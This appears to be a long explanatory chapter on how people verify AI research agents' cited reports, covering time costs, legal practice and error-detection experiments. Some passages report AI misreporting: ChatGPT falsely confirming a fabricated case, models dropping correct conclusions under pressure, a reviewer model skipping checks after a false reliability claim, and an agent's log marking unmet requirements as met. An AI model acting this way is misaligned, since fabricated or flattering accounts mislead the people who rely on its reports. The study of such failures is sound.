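Agreement is harder to interpret, because it depends on why errors happen. Suppose 5% of a report's claims are wrong and a second run repeats a correct claim 95% of the time. If the errors are random slips, the second run might repeat a wrong claim only 10% of the time. The chance that a claim in both reports is wrong is then

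(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%

But if the errors come from a misleading page that both runs read, the second run might repeat them 90% of the time. Agreement between the runs would then lower the chance of an error only from 5% to 4.7%. Two research agents that read the later papers citing the 1980 letter on addiction could easily agree that opioids are not addictive.

A person who checks an agent's output by hand can also end up relying on the agent's own source. In the *Alignment Debt* survey, most respondents who cross-checked AI output used Google, and the typical respondent consulted one source. If that source is the page the agent read, the person learns nothing about whether the page is right.

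Long reports are also hard to compare because a second run may choose different material, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Romanov and colleagues' repeated runs. Many claims will therefore appear in only one of the reports, which doesn't make them wrong. Asking a narrow question about one figure is easier than rerunning the whole query.

A system can consistently make judgements that another system would reject. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, the AI judge graded every paper four times, and all four verdicts agreed on 90% of the criteria. The researchers then had a second judge, based on a different model, grade 30 of the papers. It agreed with the original judge on 82% of the criteria, but passed 12 papers for integrity where the original had passed six. The second judge also ran in different software with different access to files, so the model may not explain the whole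 difference. Still, rerunning the original judge would not have revealed this disagreement.

### Asking a second model

Rerunning a query on a different model is a better test than repeating it on the same one, because the second model may not share the first one's tendencies. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested this on 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to choose the hidden phrase that says what the case decided from a list. In 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the right phrase in the list with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these".

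When the right phrase was missing, six ordinary language models chose a wrong one in 38% to 86% of cases. Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the ordinary models, gave a wrong citation in 18.4% of passages when used alone. Demir then accepted its answer only when a decision model from Perplexity chose the same one, and wrong citations fell to 9.4%. However, a person then had to look up more passages. The share of passages sent for review even though the right phrase was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

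Per 100 passages, the second model prevented nine wrong citations and caused about ten unnecessary lookups. It is worth using if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary lookup, and in a court filing it is far worse. The lawyer's pile would be larger than 12.7%, because somebody would also have to look at the passages with no right phrase on the list, which Demir counts as successes.

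About half of Gemini's wrong citations went uncaught because the other model picked the same wrong phrase. On one passage, all six ordinary language models, from five companies, chose the same wrong phrase. Such coincidences are more likely on a multiple-choice test because there are few wrong answers. Two models that write freely will less often invent the same false case, but they may still misread a real one in the same way.

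Two different kinds of checker may share fewer errors than two language models do. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence their human annotators had seen and asked it to judge the same numbers. It accepted 95% of the sound numbers, compared with about half for the word-matching checker. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, compared with seven for the checker. In a test on numbers they had not used to tune either method, the two methods agreed in accepting 52 numbers, and 51 of those were sound.

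### Asking the agent whether it was right

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases it had given him was real. It answered that the case existed and that he could find it in Westlaw and LexisNexis. A search of either database would have shown that it did not exist. The question was a poor test because ChatGPT had only its earlier answer to go on and no record of the case to compare it with.

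A research agent can run a new search, so a better request is to ask it to open the cited page and quote the passage that supports the claim. The reader can then look for that passage on the page. This second step makes the check useful, because a model can invent a quotation as well as a case.

Questions that hint at an answer are worse still, because they can also make a model abandon a correct one. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on artificial data with a known correct conclusion. The models most likely to reach it under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusion when pushed towards a particular answer. The test covered data analysis, not cited reports, but an analyst who asks "Isn't that figure too high?" applies the same kind of pressure. If the agent then lowers the figure, the analyst still has to open the source to find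 out which number is right.

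## How much time checking takes

A research agent can finish in minutes a search that would take a professional a day or more. The professional then has to open sources and fix mistakes, so what matters is the net time saved:

net time saved = time for the work without AI − (instructing the agent and waiting + checking + correcting)

Most published figures on checking time come from surveys that leave it unclear whether reported time savings should account for checking. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to research a market by hand. With an agent, the analyst spends half an hour on instructions and waiting, three hours checking the report and one hour correcting it, which saves 5.5 hours. The analyst might report 5.5 hours, or might report 9.5 because checking and correcting don't feel like part of using the agent. The surveys also cover AI tools in general, so they are only a rough guide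 to research agents.

### Four surveys by software companies

In the first half of 2026, Workday, Zapier, Foxit and Glean each published a survey about the time workers spend on AI output. All four sell software that they present as part of the solution, so they have a reason to make the problem look large.

The survey question closest to checking time comes from *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity* (2026), published by Foxit, which sells PDF and document software. For the study, Sapio Research surveyed 1,000 desk workers and 400 senior executives in the United States and Britain. The executives estimated that AI saved them 4 hours 36 minutes a week and that they spent 4 hours 20 minutes validating its output, a net gain of 16 minutes. The desk workers estimated that they saved 3 hours 36 minutes and spent 3 hours 50 minutes reviewing, a net loss of 14 minutes.

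These results are small differences between much larger guesses. If the desk workers spent 10% less time reviewing than they thought, their loss of 14 minutes would become a gain of nine. A more serious problem is that people may have already subtracted checking time when they estimated the time saved. If they did, Foxit's subtraction counts the checking twice, and the desk workers gain the full 3.6 hours. That would help explain why 79% of them said they felt more productive with AI.

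Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments, estimates that about 37% of the time AI saves is lost. According to its press release, *Companies Are Leaving AI Gains on the Table* (2026), this time goes to correcting errors, rewriting content and verifying output. The method section of the full report, *Beyond Productivity*, defines the lost time more narrowly, as the time respondents estimated they spent "clarifying, correcting, or rewriting low-quality AI outputs received from others".

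The 37% therefore leaves out the time people spend checking their own AI tools' output, as well as checks that find nothing wrong, which may be most checks. An employee might save four hours a week on their own tasks and lose an hour and a half to a colleague's bad slides. Comparing the two makes some sense for a whole company, because one person's saving can become another person's extra work, but it is little help in estimating how long a reader needs to check a report.

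Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports a survey of 6,000 full-time workers who mostly use computers, half of them in the United States and the rest in Britain and Australia. They saved about 11 hours a week with AI and spent 6.4 hours on what Glean calls "botsitting". Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* breaks this down into 2.3 hours giving the AI context, 2.2 hours supervising its output and 1.7 hours debugging its mistakes, so only about a third of it was checking. Glean has a commercial interest in the largest item, because it sells an AI platform that draws context from a company's internal documents.

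Glean also says that botsitting takes up 37% of the time workers spend with AI. Workday's 37% is a share of the time saved, so the two figures match only by coincidence.

Paul Leonardi, who co-wrote the Glean study, told the Miami Herald that most people don't realise how much time they spend working on the tools. This is a problem for the study's method, because such people will have trouble estimating that time in a survey.

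*Workers spend 4.5 hours per week cleaning up AI mistakes* (2026) is a report from Zapier, which sells software that links apps and AI tools into automatic workflows. For the report, the survey firm Centiment questioned 1,100 AI users at American companies with at least 250 staff over two days in November 2025. The 4.5 hours include revising, correcting and sometimes redoing AI output. Zapier did not report how many hours AI saved, so readers cannot calculate the net effect on working time from this survey.

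Zapier's *Most workers spend 3+ hours per week cleaning up AI workslop* (Boulette, 2026) reports that finance and accounting staff average 4.6 hours of cleanup a week and legal staff 3.6. Research and fact-finding was among the tasks needing the most cleanup for 52% of respondents, just behind data analysis at 55%. But staff with AI training spent five hours a week on cleanup and those without it spent two, probably because trained staff use AI more and for harder work. Long cleanup hours can therefore reflect heavy use and careful review as well as bad output.

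| Survey | Who answered | What the time covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxit | 1,400 desk workers and executives, US and UK | Validating or reviewing AI output | 3 h 50 min a week (desk workers), 4 h 20 min (executives) |
| Glean | 6,000 computer-based workers, US, UK and Australia | Giving context, supervising, debugging | 6.4 h a week, of which 2.2 h supervising |
| Zapier | 1,100 AI users at larger US companies | Revising, correcting, redoing | 4.5 h a week |
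| Workday | 3,200 full-time staff of large organisations worldwide | Clarifying, correcting or rewriting AI output from others | 37% of time saved |

Only the Foxit and Glean surveys have figures that can be used to compare checking time with time saved, and their results differ widely. In Glean's survey, supervising output takes up a fifth of the hours saved. In Foxit's, reviewing takes up 94% of the hours saved for executives and 106% for desk workers. The surveys came out three months apart, so better tools can't explain much of the gap. Differences in questions and respondents probably explain most of it.

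### Times that somebody measured

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many minutes it takes to check each citation in a research agent's report. In the study of people checking a film article against its data, participants spent at most five minutes per claim on average, but the dataset was already open in front of them.

The nearest measurement for professional work comes from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on tasks from many occupations. Lijo uses its times to work out how much faster work with AI can be. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished piece of work, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. OpenAI announced that leading models could do such tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that comparison leaves out the review. If an expert reviews every draft and all of them are good enough, the work goes only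 3.6 times as fast:

404 ÷ (4.5 + 109) ≈ 3.6

Experts rated GPT-5's draft better than the human one 39% of the time. If the reviewer redoes the other 61% from scratch, the gain almost disappears:

404 ÷ (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) ≈ 1.12

GPT-5's actual speed-up probably lies between the two figures, since some of the drafts that lost would have been acceptable or easy to repair. Today's models write better drafts, which brings the speed-up closer to the higher figure but can't raise it much further. Even with an instant draft, the work goes at most 3.7 times as fast unless the review gets shorter. The 109 minutes is how long experts took to grade work for a test, and a professional about to sign a report might take more or less time.

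People's own estimates of how long work takes can also be far from the measured time. In early 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, timed 16 experienced software developers on 246 tasks, allowing AI on only some of them. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them faster, and Lijo puts their misjudgement at about 40 percentage points. The slowdown may be out of date. In METR's follow-up in late 2025, nine returning developers took 18% less time with AI, though METR warned about which tasks and people ended up in that sample. The misjudgement is still a reason to doubt a survey result that depends on a difference of 14 minutes a week.

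### What lawyers report

The 8am survey described earlier asked lawyers and other legal staff who use AI how much time it saved them. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that 38% saved one to five hours a week, 14% six to ten, 5% 11 to 15 and 4% at least 16. Another 33% said AI improved their work without saving hours, and 6% reported no benefit, so about four in ten reported saving no time. Using the middle of each range gives an estimated average of about three and a half hours a week across all users.

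That is almost the same as the 3.6 hours Zapier's legal respondents spent on cleanup. This doesn't show that AI saves lawyers no time, because the two surveys had different respondents, and those in the 8am survey may have already allowed for cleanup in their answers.

Bloomberg Law surveyed more than 700 lawyers for *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) and called the result "not an efficiency bombshell". Its earlier analysis, *AI in Law Firms*, found that law firm lawyers saw less effect from AI in 2025 than their profession had predicted the year before. In a poll by the news site Artificial Lawyer, reported in Today's General Counsel's *The Legal Industry's AI Paradox* (2026), 42% of respondents said they had worked more since adopting AI, 50% about the same and 7% less.

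Results like these could come from heavy checking, from lawyers using AI only for small tasks, or from lawyers filling the time AI saves with more work. None of the results distinguishes between these explanations.

### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that checking is the main reason to expect little from AI in law. AI tools have no grasp of whether a statement is true, and users can't see how the tools reached an answer, yet lawyers must be honest and must not mislead a court. Yuvaraj concludes that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to check by hand, which often leaves lawyers with negligible net value.

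In a shorter comment, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis and says lawyers must verify "exhaustively". Yuvaraj argues that the cost of verification grows because mistakes hurt clients more as lawyers trust AI more. Above the Law, an American legal news site, quotes the paper's conclusion that people have "grossly overestimated" AI's value to legal practice because they underestimate the cost of verification.

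Part of this is hard to dispute. *Caveat Lector* (2024) had already said that anyone who judges the speed of a language model in legal work must also count the time and people needed to verify its output. Yuvaraj's further claim, that checking grows until it cancels the gain, is an empirical one. In *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply on the Canadian legal site Slaw, a practitioner objects that Yuvaraj's paper has no new empirical evidence. That is fair, but nobody has timed lawyers and shown that AI saves them time after full checking either.

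The time needed to check a report depends on how many citations it has and how long each takes to check. VentureBeat reports that lawyers can spend 10 to 20 hours researching a complex matter, and that Westlaw's research agent takes ten minutes on average. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the manual research would take ten hours and the agent returns a report with 80 citations that take six minutes each to check. Checking them all would take eight hours, so using the agent would save just under two hours.

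- A full check takes 80 × 6 = 480 minutes, or eight hours. The lawyer saves about two hours, less any time spent on corrections.
- A check of ten citations takes one hour, and the lawyer saves about nine.

Replacing four wrong citations at 15 minutes each cuts the time saved after a full check to one hour. If checking takes seven and a half minutes per citation, the saving disappears before any corrections. At three minutes, it is about six hours. If the manual research would have taken 20 hours, the saving after a full check at six minutes per citation is about 12 hours. The paradox therefore holds only for some reports, depending on how many minutes each citation takes to check, which nobody has measured.

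The example also suggests that checking time doesn't necessarily grow as an agent saves more time. If Westlaw made its agent ten times faster, the lawyer would save another nine minutes and have no more to check. If the stakes rose, a full check of 80 citations would still take eight hours. Checking limits the total time saved, as in the GDPval calculation, but it doesn't cancel each new saving. The exception is an agent that writes longer reports, since each extra citation takes six minutes to check.

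### Ways to spend less time checking

Law Journal Newsletters (2026), a legal publisher, notes that checking takes little work for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work. For an internal memo about whether a claim is worth pursuing, an hour spent checking the central authorities may well be enough. It isn't enough for a court filing, because the Ninth Circuit requires lawyers to read everything they cite. Random checks can also miss errors. If four of a report's 80 citations are wrong, checking ten at random will miss all four more often than not.

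Software can also make checking faster. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) lists Clearbrief, CiteRight and Lexis+ AI as products that check the accuracy of citations in AI drafts. Westlaw's agent links each citation to the case, and a lawyer can use the KeyCite citator to see whether the case is still good law. Mike Dahn, who runs Westlaw's products, told VentureBeat that the links "significantly" close the verification loop, but his company sells the agent and he offered no timings. Links save the minute or so it takes to find each case but don't shorten the reading. In the tests described earlier, citation-checking software was weakest at telling whether the cited page supports the point.

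The strongest objection to the paradox is that lawyers had to read the cases cited in the brief anyway, and the ten hours of manual research already include that reading. If a lawyer uses 20 of the agent's 80 authorities, reading all 20 takes two hours at six minutes each, or five hours at 15 minutes each, which is still half the manual time. The lawyer saves the time it would have taken to search for cases and to open the ones that were then discarded.

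This works only if the agent found the right cases. A lawyer who searches by hand also sees the discarded cases, and learns from them which arguments the other side could make. A separate search for cases the agent left out would use up some of the time saved.

Time spent checking also affects firms and their clients differently. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* describes clients who resist paying by the hour for AI-drafted documents, while verification remains fully billable. If checking takes up the time that drafting used to, a firm might lose little income, and the client would save little.

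Penalties should also push lawyers towards fuller checks. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking because courts have made the penalties for skipping a check outweigh the effort of doing one. A lawyer who weighed the penalties would do so, but the hundreds of lawyers in Charlotin's database either judged the risk differently or didn't think about it.

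### Putting a price on missed errors

Two professionals who spend different amounts of time checking the same draft may not have done the same job. Lijo gives the example of two analysts with an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One reads it against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six, leaving both errors for someone else to find.

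Lijo therefore argues that a claim about time saved needs two measurements, the minutes saved per task and the extra share of finished work that still contains an error. Dividing the first by the second gives what *Counting the Bandages* calls the break-even defect cost, the most that a missed error can cost before the faster method stops being worthwhile:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

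If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it breaks even when each extra error takes 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to correct. Someone who would need more than ten hours per error is better off not using the tool that way.

Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got the right answer. GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes but lowered accuracy by 24.5 percentage points, so it was worth using on that task only if consultants could correct a wrong answer in less than 11.5 ÷ 0.245, or about 47 minutes. That is about nine minutes longer than the whole task took without AI.

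The same division applies to the lawyer's choice between checking ten citations and checking all 80. The short check saves seven hours, or 420 minutes. If four citations are wrong and the lawyer picks ten at random, the check finds half an error on average and leaves 3.5 more in the report than a perfect full check would. The short check therefore saves time overall if each missed error would waste less than 420 ÷ 3.5 = 120 minutes on average. It makes sense for a memo in which a wrong citation would waste an hour of a colleague's time, but not for a brief in which one could lead to a sanction against the lawyer.

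### When a reader can skip the review

Lijo's model also gives an error rate below which checking costs more than it saves. In the example used earlier, where an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair and 600 to put right later, the threshold is

5 ÷ (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%

In this model, the reader should check drafts if more than 0.85% of them contain an error, and should check for longer the worse the agent is. A reader who spends the right amount of time lets through errors in 0.85% of drafts whether the agent gets 5% or 20% of them wrong, because the reader spends less time checking a better agent's drafts. Improving the agent therefore saves time, about 12 minutes per draft for a tenfold fall in the error rate, but doesn't make the checked drafts more accurate until the agent's error rate falls below 0.85%. Making errors easier to find, for instance by quoting the supporting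 passage next to each claim, improves accuracy even while the error rate is above that threshold.

It is hard to know whether an agent's error rate is below the threshold. Because *n* checks without an error rule out a rate above about 3/*n*, the reader would need to check 352 drafts in a row on the same kind of task and find no errors.

Lijo tested parts of the model in an experiment that used AI models as reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed one-page briefs containing nine financial figures for three companies, some with one planted error. It could look up one figure at a time in the companies' official filings. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and a missed error as 600 minutes, so checking all nine figures, which took 27 minutes, saved time on average when more than 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

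The reviewer mostly followed this arithmetic, but in an all-or-nothing way. In the model, checking should increase gradually as the error rate rises. When given the true error rate, the reviewer made no lookups on three-quarters of briefs at 2%, checked every figure on 54% of briefs at 5%, and checked everything at 10% and above.

When 30% of briefs contained an error but the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made no lookups on 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the finished work. When the instructions gave the true rate, no errors remained. Based on the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes per brief but lost 135. Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified didn't solve the problem. In 26 of 40 cases, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

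The experiment also included a case where skipping the review was justified. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smaller model that wrote drafts without planted errors, made no mistakes in 140 briefs. That puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, under the 4.5% threshold. About 67 clean briefs would have been enough to show that it was under the threshold. Having Sonnet 5.5 review Haiku's drafts caught no errors. It cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

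People may not behave like a model whose instructions state the price of an error. Lijo collected no data on people and tested one reviewer model on one simple task, in which the nine figures were easy to find in known documents. The result is more relevant to professionals who have a second agent check the first one's report. A reassuring remark about the first agent's record could lead the second to check very little.

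Skipping review of a research report takes a lot of evidence that the agent is reliable. In the earlier example of the funding application, the reader needed about 270 correct claims in a row, which would take 27 hours to check at six minutes each. Because errors cluster in particular reports, 270 claims from three or four reports are weaker evidence than the same number from 270 reports. At the rates Onweller and colleagues found, a reader of even the best model's reports would usually find an unsupported claim within five checks, although many such claims would set the reader back far less than 600 minutes. A clean record also applies only to the version of the agent and the kind of question that produced it, so the reader has to start the count again after a model update or a move to an unfamiliar subject.

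## Whether checking finds the errors

In the funding application example, a check finds an error nine times out of ten. In experiments where researchers know how many errors there are, people usually do much worse, even when they try hard.

A check can reveal an error only if its result depends on whether the claim is right. Suppose an AI agent reports that home visits by nurses cut readmissions by 30%, but the study found this only for patients with heart failure. A reader could spend half an hour confirming that the link opens, the journal is respectable, the abstract is about home visits, and a second AI calls the claim plausible. These checks would have the same results if the claim were true for all patients. To catch the error, the reader has to find the passage about which patients the researchers counted. A reader who makes only the other four checks will probably still feel confident,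 because they spent time checking and every result was good.

### An experiment with hidden errors

Dissanayake and colleagues studied this gap in the programming experiment that followed their interviews. They recruited 44 people who knew basic Python and analysed 36, excluding six pilot participants and two incomplete sessions. Each person worked through six short tasks, such as totalling members' charges or building class rosters, with an AI agent that wrote code directly into the file.

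Participants' code had to pass automatic tests before they could move on from a task. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it was wrong and failed the tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining third, it was wrong but passed the tests, which the researchers call a silent defect. Participants did one task of each kind in each of two rounds, in varying order, and saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the second round.

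One silent defect was in a program that should have added up each member's approved charges, subtracted refunds and ignored cancellations. The agent's code also ignored refunds. Running the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

Participants readily spotted the code that failed the tests, since the failures were hard to miss. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). The rate ranged from 9 of 12 for the refund defect to 1 of 12 for code that merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants who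 often used AI agents did no better than the others.

In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed or failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a slightly better guide, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they did not. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks they got right and 5.8 on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

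Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 tasks.

| What the participant did about the silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
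| Produced evidence of the defect, recognised it and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed it without such a targeted check | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the required tests. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks and fixed it in 26 of those (74%). In the other 36 tasks, they fixed it twice. Most participants who missed a defect had therefore done additional checks, but none that could have exposed it.

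The general checks included asking the agent to review its own code. One participant mostly copied the instructions and "asked it to handle edge cases". Another noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the program ignored capital letters, so they tested this themselves and the program failed.

In the second round, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to make additional checks (91% of tasks, compared with 92%), but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and it probably also helped that some participants had just learned that code they were sure of was wrong. One said the result suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". People at work rarely get such prompt feedback on errors they have missed.

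Seeing the tests fail may also have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence, because only six people did those 11 tasks.

### How far this applies to cited reports

Some public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries of real cases harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One gave the example of asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a case, but when the lawyer reads the case, it does not say what the tool claims.

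In one way, a cited report is easier to check than code. The programmers had to think of a test that would expose the defect, and in 34 of the 43 failures they never produced evidence of it. A citation shows the reader where to look, and for most claims, finding and reading the right passage gives them the evidence they need.

However, errors in that evidence can be harder to recognise, because a source that supports a slightly weaker claim can look like confirmation, whereas a total that should be zero and isn't is plainly wrong. Even with the data open, people checking the film article misjudged about half of the misleading claims. Reports are also much longer than these programs, and the participants had little at stake, so the 39% doesn't estimate how many errors professionals find in research reports. The finding most likely to carry over is that extra checks rarely help unless they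 are aimed at the possible error.

There seems to be no published experiment in which lawyers, analysts or academics check a research agent's cited report for planted errors. The closest is a small test in *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), which presents an AI system that runs its own data analyses. The team generated a paper from one of the system's projects, on predicting the effects of protein mutations, and added statements that misrepresented the project's code or records. Eight reviewers had an hour to find the errors.

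Four of them received the paper and the code. They reported 21 problems, about five each, but only one matched a planted error. The other four also had the system's full records and an AI "audit agent" that could search them. They reported 33 problems, and 14 matched. The problems that matched no planted error could have been real faults or false alarms.

With four people in each group, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The second group had both an assistant and more evidence, so the test cannot separate their effects. A companion test suggests that the evidence matters a great deal. Queen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol look for false claims in the system's reports and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct. The model scored 0.97 out of 1 with the research records and 0.27 with the report alone.

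Academic peer reviewers miss most errors planted in ordinary manuscripts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises older trials of peer review. In one, 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two of the eight weaknesses inserted into a manuscript, and 16% found none. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, and short training helped only modestly. Peer reviewers judge more than errors, so a professional who reads a report specifically to verify it might do better.

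Omissions may be the hardest errors to find. AI systems can detect many planted errors, as GPT-5 did in the legal test by Liu and colleagues. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions of information.

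### Putting the evidence in front of the reader

Experiments with tools that show people the evidence mostly find that people check faster. It is less clear that they catch more errors, though they should if they had been missing errors because they never saw the evidence.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each at a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that logs its steps with screenshots. In one task of the first study, participants asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 got a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and had estimated it. Three of those participants noticed but still did not work out the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent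 was not on the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The next study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

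In the final study, 12 new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They had the usual log for four answers and a new interface for the other four. The interface linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the log and marked the requirements the agent had met. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new interface, compared with 271 seconds with the usual log. Their overall accuracy was 77% with the interface and 73% with the log.

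The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that even that small gain came from no longer rejecting two right answers. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The likely reason is that the researchers had based the marks on the agent's own log. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick next to that requirement.

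*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on, opens live copies with the agent's filters and searches restored, and highlights the relevant parts. Fourteen people at a research university used it for four tasks and used an ordinary interface, with the agent's answer and source links, for another four. Both interfaces included a log of the agent's steps. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the right answer for each task.

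When participants succeeded, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. They submitted the right answer in 82% of tasks with HANSEL and 75% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 tasks (68%) with HANSEL and 17 of 28 (61%) without it. Average confidence rose much more than accuracy, from 4.8 out of seven without HANSEL to 6.1 with it. That average combines right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how much of the extra confidence was misplaced.

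How people worked helps explain the results. With the ordinary interface, they often repeated the agent's search in their own browser, which was slow but gave them an independent result. With HANSEL, they completed half of the successful tasks without leaving the tool, where they could not see a page that would have changed the answer if the agent had never visited it. Zhang and colleagues also observed that some participants mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, and accepted the answer without looking closely at whether those actions were correct.

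Participants' opinions of such tools are therefore poor evidence that the tools help them find errors. In *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 14 researchers reviewed long agent runs with a new interface and a standard one. They said the new one gave them a clearer view of the agent's decisions and reduced their workload, but these ratings do not show whether it helped them catch more mistakes.

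### Passages and explanations

How well people find errors depends heavily on what the tool shows them. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, asked 162 people from an online panel to judge AI answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an AI's explanation of the answer.

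The people with explanations were fastest, at 25 seconds per correct judgement, compared with 33 for those with paragraphs and 46 for those with the full article. Their overall accuracy was 81%, compared with 83% and 86%, and these differences were not statistically significant. However, the people with explanations accepted 87% of the answers, when only about 70% were right.

The high acceptance rate means that they missed many errors. Accuracy counts right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, while acceptance counts right answers accepted and wrong answers accepted. With 30% of answers wrong, the share of wrong answers that people caught is therefore

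(accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the group with explanations, this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 40%. The same calculation gives about 74% for the group with the full article and 81% for the group with paragraphs. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements.

The experiment probably makes AI explanations look more harmful than they generally are. Irons and colleagues asked the model to justify each answer, though it sometimes argued that the answer was wrong. Participants knew only that a different AI would check the answer and explain its view. A model that looked for reasons to doubt the answer might have helped them more. Still, the result suggests that asking an agent to explain why its claim is correct is risky, because a fluent justification can make a wrong claim easier to accept.

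How well paragraphs worked depended on the kind of answer. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were most accurate, though their lead over the group with paragraphs could be due to chance. A few matching paragraphs can leave out a qualification that would show a summary is wrong.

*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate kind of citation for AI answers about scientific papers. The reader clicks on a sentence to see the separate claims it contains. Opening a claim shows passages from all the papers the answer cites, sorted by whether they support or contradict it, with a link to each passage in its paper. If a passage relies on another study, the reader can often open that study's evidence too.

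Fifteen people, including nine doctoral students and five medical students, examined one claim with the new tool and another with a chat program loaded with the same papers. They had ten minutes for each, then rewrote the claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who did not know which tool had been used for each claim gave the rewritten claims an average of 4.0 for the new tool and 2.9 for the chat program. The grades for factual correctness were 4.1 and 3.1.

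Participants also remembered more of the evidence with the new tool, although the researchers had drawn the memory questions from the tool's list. One said that with the chat program "the onus was on me" to ask for the opposing view. The programmers faced a similar burden when they had to think of a test themselves.

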